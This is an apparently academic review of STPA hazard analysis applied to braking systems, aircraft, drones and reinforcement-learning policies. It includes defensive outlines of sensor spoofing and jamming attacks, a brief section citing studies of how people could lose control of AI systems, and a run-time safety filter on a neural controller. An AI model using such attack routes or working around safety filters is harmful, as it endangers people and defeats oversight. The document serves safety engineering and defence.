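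### From combinations to formulas and test cases

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, software engineers at the University of Stuttgart, carried the idea through to testing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, start from Thomas's combinations and turn each hazardous one into a "refined" UCA. It consists of the control action, the combination of values, whether the danger lies in giving or withholding the command, and, for a command that is given, whether it is hazardous at any time, too early or too late. Fixed rules then convert the refined UCA into a requirement in words and into a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. For UCA-2, the rule would produce:

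G((moving ∧ car following ∧ no obstacle) → ¬ hard braking)

G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and". For a withheld command, the rule requires the controller to give it at the next time step. This is stricter than UCA-1 itself. At 20 metres per second, an obstacle stays in the "close" range for half a second before H-1 occurs, but in a simulation with steps of a hundredth of a second, the formula allows the controller only one step to give the command.

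Next, the engineer draws a model of the software as a set of states, with the safety requirements as conditions on the transitions between them. A model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the model allows, checks the model against the formulas and returns a counterexample if the model violates one. The engineer corrects the model until it passes. Another program then traces paths through the model to produce test cases meant to cover every state, transition condition and safety requirement. It also records which requirement each test belongs to, so the engineer can trace a failed test back to a UCA.

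Automatic translation does not protect against mistakes in the formulas. In the running example of a train door, the requirement forbids the controller to close an open door while someone is in the doorway. The printed formula describes a door that is already closed, so a controller could shut an open door on a passenger without violating it. The rule for late commands has a more serious flaw because, as printed, it requires that "context until command" never be true. In standard temporal logic, "context until command" is true whenever the command is given, so every controller that ever gives the command would violate the rule.

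Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tried the method on the software of an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car a set distance behind the vehicle ahead and can stop and restart the car. They used a robot built from a Lego Mindstorms EV3 kit in place of a real car. A trial this small can show that the tools work together from start to finish, but not how many faults the tests would catch in a production vehicle.

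The formulas and the model use the controller's own variables, such as a stored value for "person in doorway", so the method is limited when testing disturbed signals. If a faulty sensor reports an empty road, braking software can satisfy every formula while the car drives into an obstacle. In a simulation, the tester knows where the obstacle really is and can use that position to check for the unsafe control action.

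### Twenty-seven unsafe control actions in an automated vehicle

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, also applied the step to a fully automated vehicle that the German company Continental was developing. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise from malfunctioning electronics. The team identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 UCAs and 129 scenarios that could lead to them.

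One control action is the trajectory, which the driving platform sends to the motion controller. It is a series of points in time, each with a position, velocity, acceleration and several other values. Unsafe control action UCA-1 in the analysis is that the platform "does not provide a valid trajectory" to the motion controller "while driving too fast on a highway". The corresponding constraint requires the platform to always provide a valid trajectory while driving on a highway.

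The constraint improves on the UCA by dropping the words "too fast". Those words left the speed undefined and made the context too narrow, since a car without a trajectory is in danger at any highway speed. The word "valid" is a separate problem because it makes the description cover two kinds of failure: a command that is not given, such as a trajectory that never arrives, and a command with the wrong content, such as a trajectory with the wrong curvature. A tester would have to simulate the first by deleting the message and the second by altering a number in it.

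The ratio of hazards to UCAs is also unusual. The braking example had two hazards and seven UCAs for a single command, whereas this analysis had 176 hazards and 27 UCAs for the whole platform. The difference is probably due largely to hazards that include their causes. For example, the hazard linked to UCA-1 is that the vehicle lost steering control because it received a wrong torque value.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues took the contexts from the risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires, which lists the situations a vehicle may encounter. This is a practical source of variables, since engineers at a car company will already have the list. It needs some editing first, because their variable for the type of road has the values highway, parking, intersection, mountain, city and urban, and the last two overlap. The risk assessment also ranks hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability,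 which STPA does not do.

They conclude that STPA is effective and efficient, but they did not compare it with another method on the same vehicle and left an evaluation with Continental's safety engineers for later work.

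## Tracing unsafe control actions to faults, disturbances and attacks

The seven unsafe control actions in the braking example describe what the brake controller must not do. In step 4, the analyst looks for why the controller might give an unsafe command or withhold one that the situation requires, and why a safe command might not take effect. The analyst writes each reason as a loss scenario.

The second question matters because a hazard can occur without any UCA. For example, the brake controller may request full braking at the right moment while a hydraulic leak leaves the brakes without pressure. An analyst who worked only from the list of UCAs would have no reason to consider the leak, because the controller's command was correct.

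### Causes at each point of the loop

Leveson and Thomas look for causes first in the controller. It may break or lose power. Its control algorithm may be wrong because the programmers made a mistake, the specification was wrong, or the system has changed since the algorithm was written. A common flaw is to assume that an earlier command worked. An aircraft's automatic braking software may withhold a command because it wrongly registers the aircraft as already braking, and without feedback from the brakes it cannot correct the error. The controller may also carry out an unsafe command from another controller, such as a driver who switches automatic braking off at the wrong time.

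The remaining cause is a process model that does not match reality, which can happen in four ways:

- The controller receives false feedback.
- It receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or never.
- The design does not include the feedback at all.

Correct feedback can mislead a controller when it measures something slightly different from what the controller needs. During anti-skid braking, an aircraft's wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. Software that treats zero wheel speed as proof that the aircraft has stopped will then withhold the brake command while the aircraft is still rolling.

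A scenario that ends with "the controller did not receive the touchdown signal" is unfinished, because engineers cannot prevent the problem without knowing its cause. Leveson and Thomas list several possible causes. The wheels may slide on a film of water and turn too slowly, a filter may delay the wheel speed reading, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting signals, or a sensor may fail. Only the last is a component failure. Similarly, the spoilers and reversers at Warsaw stayed locked after touchdown because the aircraft's systems had not yet detected the landing.

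The analyst then follows the command down to the process. The command may get lost, arrive late or change on the way. The actuator may respond weakly, obey a conflicting command, or act without a command. Even when the actuator works, the process may not respond as expected. For example, an aircraft's brakes may grip the wheels, but the wheels may slide on a wet runway.

Conflicts between controllers depend on how the design combines their commands. The brakes in the example follow the harder braking request, so a driver who presses the pedal lightly cannot weaken automatic braking. If they followed the most recent request instead, a light press on the pedal could cancel an emergency stop.

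### Four classes of scenario

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a fixed form for scenarios, comparable to the five-part form of a UCA. It sorts them into four classes according to where the loop goes wrong. For Mars Polar Lander, the UCA is that the computer shuts off the engines while the lander is in the air:

| Class | Location | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The feedback correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the computer shuts off the engines. |
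| 2 | Feedback path | The lander is in the air, but the feedback does not show it. |
| 3 | Control path | The computer does not send the shutdown command, but the engines receive one. |
| 4 | Controlled process | The engines do not receive a shutdown command, but they stop anyway. |

Classes 1 and 2 cover the reasons the controller would give the unsafe command. In classes 3 and 4, the controller behaves correctly but something else has the same effect. Thomas provides a version of each class for each of the four UCA types, 16 templates in all.

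After filling in a template, the analyst looks for causes that involve a failure and then for causes that do not. In class 2, "no failure" means that the touchdown sensor responded to its input as specified. If it reported a touchdown before landing, something other than the ground must have moved it enough to trigger it, such as the jolt of a leg unfolding. This reasoning could lead an analyst to ask about the jolt, but Thomas wrote the example with the accident report available, so it does not show that an analyst would have found the jolt in 1999.

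Causes from two classes can also combine, as they did in the lander's loss. The false touchdown signal belongs to class 2, and the software's later use of the stored reading belongs to class 1. Engineers could have removed the first cause by keeping the jolt from triggering the sensor, or the second by clearing the stored reading from memory.

Reviewers can easily check coverage of the four classes, but the list of causes within each class is open-ended. Thomas expects many of the answers to come from specialists who know the system. He reports that in every trial he lists, from nuclear power to car software, the templates led to scenarios that people had overlooked. A second search of a system will often find something the first one missed, however, so these trials don't show how much the templates contributed. Thomas also concedes that the templates add rules and take longer to teach.

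Thomas also advises analysts to look for a design solution as soon as they have a broad scenario, and to add detail only if they find none. This saves designers work, but anyone reproducing the scenario in simulation still needs the detail, because they must specify which value to change, by how much and when.

### From a withheld brake command to a signal

Tracing UCA-1, the braking command withheld near an obstacle, requires more design details, which are illustrative here. The combining software reports an obstacle only if both the radar and the camera detect one, which reduces false alarms. It takes the distance from the radar. At speed v, the controller requests full braking when the measured gap falls to v² / (2 × 8) + 0.5v. The car travels at 20 metres per second in every scenario, so this gap is 35 metres. The driver does not intervene.

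- **LS-1, radar gap too long.** A lorry parked 15 metres beyond the obstacle returns a stronger echo, and the radar reports the distance to the lorry. The controller starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 8.9 metres per second.
- **LS-2, camera gap missing.** Low sun blinds the camera. The combining software treats the radar echo as a false alarm and reports that the road is clear, so the controller never brakes.
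- **LS-3, measured gap late.** An overloaded processor delays the measured gap by 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 14 metres. Braking starts at 21 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second.
- **LS-4, measured speed too low.** A damaged sensor misses one wheel pulse in four and reports 15 metres per second. The controller calculates that it can wait until the gap is 21.6 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7.4 metres per second.
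- **LS-5, on/off setting missing.** A dip in voltage restarts the controller. It starts up with automatic braking off and waits for the driver's setting, which the car sends only when the driver changes it.
- **LS-6, no signal disturbed.** Every reading is correct, but the programmers made the controller ignore stationary objects so that it would not brake for road signs.

Two more scenarios lead to the same hazard, H-1, although the controller gives the right command:

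- **LS-7, braking command missing.** A connector has worked loose, and the brakes never receive the command.
- **LS-8, outside disturbance.** The brakes respond, but the road is wet and the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared. It hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second.

LS-2 and LS-6 both result from attempts to prevent H-2, unnecessary hard braking in front of another car. Removing the camera check or the filter for stationary objects would therefore make H-2 more likely. A better solution might be to brake at up to 3 metres per second squared when only the radar detects an obstacle. Braking this gently does not count as H-2, and it would stop the car if it began early enough.

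LS-6 requires no adversary because the flaw is in the algorithm. A tester who ran only simulations with corrupted signals would see the car crash in all of them and might blame the corruption. Running the same approach with correct signals first would reveal the flaw.

Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing scenarios to a list of factors such as "radar error" and "delay", because factors can combine. If the measured gap is b metres too long and arrives d seconds late, the controller starts braking at a true gap of 35 − b − 20d metres. The car needs at least 25 metres to avoid H-1, so b + 20d must be no more than 10. An error of 6 metres leaves a gap of 29 metres, and a delay of a quarter of a second leaves 30, so neither causes the hazard alone. Together they leave only 24 metres, so tests that disturb one signal at a time would miss the hazard.

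### Attacks as causes of the same command

An attacker who wanted the car to crash could deliberately cause most of these scenarios. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for such cases. STPA-Sec begins with losses and works back to the system states that make them possible, regardless of who or what causes those states. Security analysts often begin instead with threats, meaning possible attackers and their methods.

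In Leveson and Thomas's version, the analyst uses the same UCAs to analyze attacks, but also asks at each point of the loop how an adversary could inject, fake, alter or intercept the signal, or learn what it contains. The analyst also asks whether an adversary could introduce a flaw into the control algorithm. In the aircraft example, an attacker might fake a low wheel speed, flood the network to delay the true reading, block that reading, or cut the sensor's power. Like a wet runway or a broken sensor, each of these leads the controller to withhold the brake command.

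The same substitutions work for the car. An attacker could transmit a false radar echo (LS-1), shine a bright lamp into the camera (LS-2), flood the car's internal network (LS-3), alter the speed message (LS-4), send a false "off" setting (LS-5) or block the braking command (LS-7). UCA-1 and its constraint do not change. Braking gently on a radar echo alone would help against both sun glare and the lamp.

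Leveson (2020) argues for a single definition that covers safety and security, partly to direct attention beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out. Treating an attack as another cause makes sense when engineers are looking for dangerous commands, but it works less well when they are choosing a defence. A checksum, a number calculated from a message to reveal accidental changes, will catch most random corruption, but an attacker who can write messages can usually calculate a matching checksum. An attacker can also produce a 6-metre error and a quarter-second delay during the same approach, though the two may rarely coincide by accident.

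### A reconnaissance mission

An analysis that starts from losses needs people who know what those losses are. For a military aircraft, commanders hold some of that knowledge, but they may know little about the aircraft's software. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) therefore hold a structured meeting, called the War Room, before applying a modified form of STPA-Sec. They tried it on a small unmanned aircraft that films enemy activity for use in other operations. An analyst led the discussion with two commanders and two of the system's designers.

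The commanders defined success as a clear, continuous video of the area, whatever it showed, and failure as missing a real threat. The analyst then asked what they would do if parts of the system stopped working. The mission would fail without video, and the commanders might have to send soldiers instead. If satellite positioning stopped working, the mission could continue because the aircraft's inertial navigation would take over.

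Carter and colleagues used the answers to rank three losses. The first was the loss of people or equipment because information was wrong or missing, the second was the loss of classified technology or knowledge, and the third was harm caused by losing control of a system. Losing the aircraft itself mattered less because it was small. They then identified three hazards: no information, wrong information, and loss of control of the aircraft above an area where it must not come down. They gave each hazard a worst case, such as an undetected imminent threat.

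The control structure has five levels: the mission's planners, the pilot, the autopilot, the aircraft's control motors and camera, and the physical environment. The published table of UCAs covers four commands from the planners, including the choice of area to observe. If the planners do not choose an area, the aircraft collects no information. If they choose the wrong one or choose too late, the information is useless or misleading. The resulting constraint requires the chosen area to include the whole area of operations of any mission that needs the reconnaissance.

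Carter and colleagues conclude that the integrity of the video feed should receive top priority. This result is useful to people with a limited security budget, and it would have been different for an aircraft with a different mission. But it follows mainly from the ranking of losses. The published analysis does not trace a UCA by the pilot or autopilot to a false video signal. The only attack it works through is in a separate example, an armed aircraft on a strike mission, where blocking a sensor leads the operator to fire while friendly forces are in the target area.

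The questions about lost functions also do not cover false signals. An aircraft that loses satellite positioning can switch to its backup, but it may not switch if it receives a false position. It could then send a clear, continuous video of the wrong place, which would meet the commanders' definition of success if nobody checked the location. For each signal in the control structure, an analyst should therefore ask about false values as well as missing ones.

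### Two teams and a drone swarm

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute gave the attacker a version of the method as well. Their wargame concerned a drone swarm guarding the perimeter of a military base. One human operator tells an AI agent what the swarm should do, and the agent sends mission commands to the drones' flight controls. A computer vision model detects people and objects in the sensor data.

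The defending blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attacking red team chose losses to cause and looked for UCAs that would lead to them. The red team did not fully know the design, so it worked out which responsibilities any such system would need, including planning the mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising events to report. The real design included all the responsibilities the red team identified. An attacker may therefore be able to guess much of a control structure from the system's purpose.

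Both teams identified the same four losses, but the blue team ranked death and injury first, while the red team ranked the loss of sensitive information first. The blue team also overlooked a hazard that the red team found, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks aimed at one UCA, in which a drone does not issue an alert although an unidentified person is present:

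- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed because the blue team had planned to identify its own forces with visual tags.
- Intruders wear printed patterns designed to make the vision model overlook them. The blue team had considered countermeasures, but the outcome remained open until someone could test them in practice.
- Intruders create ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere. The drone leaves its route to investigate, as designed, and misses the real intruders. The blue team had no countermeasure, and the attack succeeded.

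The decoy attack works without a false signal because the sensors correctly report something ambiguous and the drone follows its instructions. A tester who could change only sensor readings and messages would miss this attack, so an adversary in simulation sometimes needs to change the surroundings too.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten were at least partly successful. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, and the blue team did anticipate about half. No blue team used another method, so the exercise cannot show whether half is a good result. The unresolved outcome of the printed patterns suggests that the teams judged attacks at least partly by discussion. The exercise does show why defenders should have a second group examine their analysis.

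### What the attacker can reach

A list of losses describes what an attacker might want to cause, but not what the attacker can reach. An analyst cannot tell from UCA-1 whether a false radar echo is easier to produce than a false speed message. That depends on whether someone can send the echo from the roadside and whether changing the message requires access to the car's wiring. Without this knowledge, engineers might spend their budget defending against an attack that nobody could carry out.

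Several researchers have looked for ways to fill the gap. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* considers whether analysts should combine STPA-Sec with threat modelling, which systematically examines how someone could attack a system. *SAFE and Secure* describes a different hazard analysis that explicitly models the adversary. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also criticises STPA-Sec for giving analysts too little guidance and neglecting information security concerns such as confidentiality.

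Defenders of the method can reply that designers control their system's structure but have little influence over who attacks it. Lists of known attacks go out of date, while a constraint such as "the car must stay at least its stopping distance from an obstacle" applies even to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Starting from losses also reduces the work, because analysts need to study an attacker's access only to signals that can contribute to a loss.

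Analysts can partly address confidentiality by including the disclosure of secrets among the losses, as was done in both the reconnaissance analysis and the wargame. The blue team, for example, listed sending information over an unsecured channel as a hazard. But an eavesdropper does not change any command, so an analyst using the four types of UCA will find the problem only by treating sending the data as a control action.

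The reply justifies doing the work in this order, but analysts still need to learn about access from a separate source. The red team in the wargame planned reconnaissance to reduce its uncertainty about the system, and Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues used a list of known attacks in their study of sensor attacks.

### Checking that a scenario can occur

A written scenario may also be physically impossible, regardless of what an attacker can access. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, combined formal logic with a driving simulator to check for this. In their example, a controller must lock a car's doors while the car is moving and unlock them when it stops. It detects movement from pulses that a sensor produces as the wheels turn.

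Innes and colleagues wrote the design as a chain of statements, where ⇔ means that two statements are either both true or both false:

car moving ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ wheel pulses ⇔ lock signal ⇔ doors locked

The link between wheel pulses and the lock signal is the constraint on the controller. The other three links are assumptions about the car and the road. A logic program can prove that if all four hold, the doors are locked exactly when the car is moving.

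Each assumption then becomes a place to look for a loss scenario. If turning wheels no longer produce pulses, the sensor has failed, and if the lock signal no longer locks the doors, the signal or the lock has failed. But the link between movement and turning wheels can break without any component failure. When Innes and colleagues replaced this last assumption with one that allows a car to move without its wheels turning, the proof no longer worked. They also used the program to prove the opposite result, that a controller obeying its constraint would leave such a car's doors unlocked.

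Logic cannot determine whether a car can move in this way, so Innes and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator for automated driving. They translated "moving" and "wheels turning" into eight groups of physical quantities, including speed, wheel torque, and the friction of the tyres and road. The assumption failed in simulation when the road's friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.5 or less while the car was moving. The car skidded on its wheels, so their rotation no longer indicated whether it was moving. They relate this example to the Warsaw accident.

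Most drivers could have predicted this result, and Innes and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They translated the logic into simulator settings by hand, which would take much longer for a complex system. Their logic also doesn't model delays, so it could not express LS-3, in which a correct gap reaches the brake controller too late. Still, the two tools complement each other, because the logic identifies the assumption to attack and so leaves far fewer conditions to search in the simulator.

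An engineer could test LS-2 in the same way, by searching for a case that breaks the assumption that the camera detects every obstacle the radar detects. The search would vary the sun's position, the weather and the obstacle's colour. A crash in simulation would show that the scenario is possible under the simulator's rules, but the engineer would still have to judge whether real cameras behave similarly. If the search found nothing, the engineer would need to check how the simulator models glare, because a simulated camera that low sun cannot blind would pass even if LS-2 could happen on a real road.

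## When the controller is a learned policy

In LS-6, the car hits the obstacle because programmers made the brake controller ignore stationary objects. An analyst can find that flaw by reading the specification or the code. If engineers had instead trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in a simulation where almost every stationary object was a road sign, the learned policy might also ignore stationary obstacles, but nobody would have written an instruction to do so. The flaw would lie somewhere in the thousands of weights of a neural network, and an analyst could find it only by testing the policy or studying its training.

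The process model also becomes unreadable. Engineers could look up the stored value that meant "landed" in Mars Polar Lander's software. When a neural network estimates whether an obstacle is close, the estimate is an unlabelled pattern in its internal values. An analyst can still check the network's inputs against the context table, but can't see what the network does with them.

The four types of UCA are also harder to apply, because the analyst has to be able to tell when a controller gives a command. A braking policy might output a deceleration between 0 and 8 metres per second squared, many times a second. If the output flickered between the two extremes and averaged 4, the stopping distance would double compared with full braking. The analyst couldn't identify this danger from any single output, and would have to judge the outputs over time.

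Finally, the policy's behaviour depends on the conditions it was trained in. The written rule for when to brake applies at 30 metres per second just as it does at 20, but a policy trained only at speeds up to 25 may behave unpredictably at 30. Engineers call this difference between training and use distributional shift. It can cause an unsafe control action even when no component has failed and every signal is correct.

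### RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method by treating the network as a closed box and dividing its mission into a sequence of phases, such as takeoff, obstacle avoidance and landing. It keeps step 1, the losses and hazards, but replaces the control structure in step 2 with these phases. The analyst finds the phases by following the mission through time, asking specialists, or grouping situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar.

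The policy still trains on the whole mission, because training each phase separately could lose strategies that span several phases. The analyst splits only the evaluation, building a short test for each phase that starts the policy in the relevant situation and scores it on the part of the reward for that phase.

The analyst then looks for UCAs in each phase and runs simulations to find out when they occur. Senczyszyn and colleagues call this coverage-guided perturbation testing. It places a grid over the possible disturbances and takes more samples where they matter most. They suggest these ranges:

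- **Sensors:** random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, a delay of up to five frames, and up to half the field of view blocked.
- **Actuators:** a lag of up to five time steps, and the same range of noise.
- **Surroundings:** wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog from none to full density, and moving obstacles.

A full grid of disturbance levels grows as quickly as a context table. Five levels for each of the seven disturbances with a numerical range would give 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations, and flying each one 20 times would take more than 1.5 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive search as future work, and a learned adversary is one way to do this.

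Engineers can use the results to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate or to change the training. They might change the reward function to penalise the behaviour that led to the hazard. They might also add a curriculum, a series of training stages that make the disturbance gradually stronger. The analyst then repeats the tests on the new policy until it meets the safety criteria.

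In ordinary STPA, the analyst reasons from the control structure to a loss scenario that identifies a cause. In this procedure, the analyst records the conditions in which the policy fails and looks for correlations, so a loss scenario may show that collisions are more common in strong wind without explaining what the network does wrong.

### A drone among trees

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery drone modelled on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadcopter. The drone had to fly through a forest at no more than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver its load within half a metre of the target. The hazards were flying too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the target, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. They trained the policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement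 learning algorithm.

The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side. Without wind, it succeeded in all 20 flights. Its success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

When three trees stood together in still air, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures to a UCA in which the policy does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough. They write that in the 9-metre wind the policy sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

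The flight paths alone are not enough to show that the policy was at fault. A drone that receives the right command and is then blown into a tree follows much the same path as one that receives a weak command. In Thomas's four classes of scenario, the first case would fall under the controlled process and the second under the controller. At the highest setting, the wind was also faster than the drone's speed limit, so some of those flights may have been impossible for any policy to complete safely.

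Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the policy is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles that do not vary in size. That is hard to accept, because the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, which is a hazard in their own analysis whether or not a collision follows. Twenty flights is also a small sample. A drone that failed one flight in seven would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20.

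To improve the policy, the researchers added training stages with stronger wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The 2026 paper omits the results for lack of space. In an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to the curriculum raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. This is encouraging, but the slides do not give the number of flights or show whether the new policy also handled clustered trees. The slides also state that the original policy kept the minimum separation in still air, which differs from the paper's account.

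The study provides little evidence about disturbed signals, because wind and extra trees change the drone's surroundings rather than its signals. The reported tests include no sensor noise, blocked view or delay, although the method provides for all of them. The study also does not compare the method with ordinary testing, and an engineer might well have tested the drone in wind without using STPA.

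Senczyszyn and colleagues state that RL-STPA "cannot provide formal guarantees" for neural policies. Perturbation tests can miss rare failures, and the simulator may leave out something that matters in the real world. The division into phases still depends on human judgement.

### Testing a braking policy

In the braking example, suppose a learned policy replaces the brake controller. It receives the measured gap and speed and outputs a deceleration. The phases could be driving on an empty road, approaching an obstacle, braking, and standing still.

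For the approach at 20 metres per second, the analyst tests gap errors of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres together with delays of 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 seconds. The written controller needs no simulation, because it avoids H-1 whenever the error plus 20 times the delay is at most 10 metres, which holds for 10 of the 25 combinations. The policy has no such formula, so the analyst must simulate all 25. At twenty approaches per combination, that takes 500 runs, which the analyst would have to repeat at other speeds. The policy's safe combinations may also follow no simple pattern. For example, it could avoid H-1 with an error of 9 metres but not with 6 if training happened to include more of the larger errors.

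To send the failures back into training, engineers can adapt the penalty that Senczyszyn and colleagues used to score the drone. With g as the gap and s as the stopping distance, the penalty whenever g is less than s would be:

−5 × (s − g) / s

Senczyszyn and colleagues used the drone's own laser sensor to measure its distance, which works only while the sensor is accurate. If the car's true gap is 20 metres but the sensor reads 26 metres, the true gap gives a penalty of −1 and the measured gap gives none. The policy would then receive no penalty in the cases the test was meant to cover. The penalty should therefore use the simulator's true gap, even though the policy sees only the reading.

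The reward also needs a penalty for H-2, unnecessary hard braking. Without it, the policy could avoid H-1 by braking all the time. After each round of training, the analyst has to repeat the tests for both hazards, because a policy that has learned to rely less on long readings may start to brake on empty roads.

### STPA-RL

*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to help the analyst find loss scenarios in step 4. The system under analysis does not have to contain a neural network. The case study is the platform screen door, the barrier between a station platform and the track.

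The analyst carries out the first three steps by hand and turns the results into a Markov decision process, the mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. The process model's variables become the states, and the control actions become the agent's actions. The analyst also sets the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent receives a reward for a safe action and a penalty for an unsafe one.

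After training, the program runs the agent repeatedly and stores every path it takes. A path that ends in a hazard becomes a candidate loss scenario, consisting of the last safe action, the unsafe action after it, and the states in between. Counting these paths shows which hazards occur most often in the model.

With this, the analyst no longer has to trace long sequences of events by hand. But the agent can reach only states that the analyst has put in the model, and the counts depend on the probabilities the analyst chose. Because the agent is rewarded for avoiding hazards, the stored paths are the mistakes of a controller that usually avoids them, and an adversary would search for hazards more directly.

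### Adding the training process to the control structure

A learned policy may ignore stationary obstacles because someone built a simulation without them. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, found that analysts rarely look for such causes in a system's development. They collected 144 papers by keyword and kept 31 that applied STPA to systems with learning components. Only two of the 31 modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined the inside of a component. Four used the analysis to produce test cases.

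The DeepSTPA extension fills the first gap by adding the developers and their work to the control structure. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the stages of that work are preparing the simulated environment, training, evaluation and deployment. DeepSTPA fills the second gap by dividing the network into its layers and showing the values that pass between them.

The DeepSTPA paper demonstrates its method on an automatic emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network. The network estimates the future reward from each possible action, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Plain STPA of the operating car finds that the network may not provide the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA also lists developer errors, including an incomplete reward function and badly chosen training settings, and faults within the network, including an error in the estimated rewards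 and a layer that scans its input too coarsely to pick up enough detail.

Adding the developers is useful because it connects a dangerous command to a person who can correct its cause. An engineer who reads "incomplete reward function" can check whether the reward penalises H-2. The division into layers is less convincing. An analyst can ask what happens if the measured gap is 6 metres too long, but usually can't say whether a number passing between two layers is too high or too late, because it has no agreed meaning. A layer that scans too coarsely is also a cause of unsafe commands rather than a command, so by the five-part form of a UCA it belongs in step 4. Qi and colleagues do not show by experiment that such a layer would make a car brake late.

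The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with an earlier STPA of emergency braking on six attributes. It rates the hazards and causes found by DeepSTPA as comprehensive and those found by plain STPA as partial. DeepSTPA also covered development and causes inside the network, but it took more time and was harder to use. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and no count of hazards supports them. The choice of diagrams also largely determined the result, because DeepSTPA's showed the whole development process and the other contained only sensors, a controller and actuators. Plain STPA does not require such a narrow diagram, and Thomas's analysis of a self-driving test car, for example, included the engineers and managers who ran the tests.

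*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one system to turn sensor data into driving commands. It uses a modular version, in which separate parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning are trained together but exchange values through defined interfaces. The example system drives on highways and alerts a person to take over when necessary.

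The analysis covers five stages: designing the simulated roads, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Kou and colleagues list 14 representative UCAs, 11 of which occur before deployment. In one, the developers leave out vehicles weaving past each other at highway ramps. In another, training does not prepare the perception module to detect small debris on the road. Kou and colleagues identify too few examples, poor labels and an unsuitable network as possible causes of the debris problem, and respond with a dedicated training set and a design that detects features of different sizes.

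The modular design is easier to test than DeepSTPA's layers because a predicted path sent from one module to another has a meaning. A tester can delay the path or shift it sideways and watch what the car does. One of the listed causes is such a delay, which leaves the planner with outdated predictions. However, modules trained together may learn to compensate for each other's errors, so a value that looks wrong on its own may be harmless.

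Kou and colleagues also designed monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path. Depending on the risk, the car would ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, escalate to another function or switch the system off. Problems found on the road would go back to the developers. Kou and colleagues report no test of the monitors. They claim that a plain STPA would miss most of these UCAs, but they did not carry one out on the same car to support this.

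Researchers have also applied STPA to AI systems other than vehicles. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin-dosing policy and an image generator, and found that STPA's steps still apply but need adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts for identifying how people could lose control of an AI system, though only for a simple control loop in operation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model.

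### A neural flight controller with a safety filter

Engineers can also limit what a learned policy's commands can do without explaining how the policy chooses them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to such a design for a hypothetical flight test. A neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A run-time assurance system, which is a conventional program between the network and the flight controls, checks each command and changes it if the wingman would otherwise come too close to the lead or leave the permitted area.

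The program changes the command as little as possible. In simplified form, it chooses the command u that solves:

minimise ‖u_desired − u‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0

Here u_desired is the network's command, h is how far the aircraft is inside a safety limit, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The constant α determines how early the filter acts. The aircraft may approach the limit, but more slowly the closer it gets.

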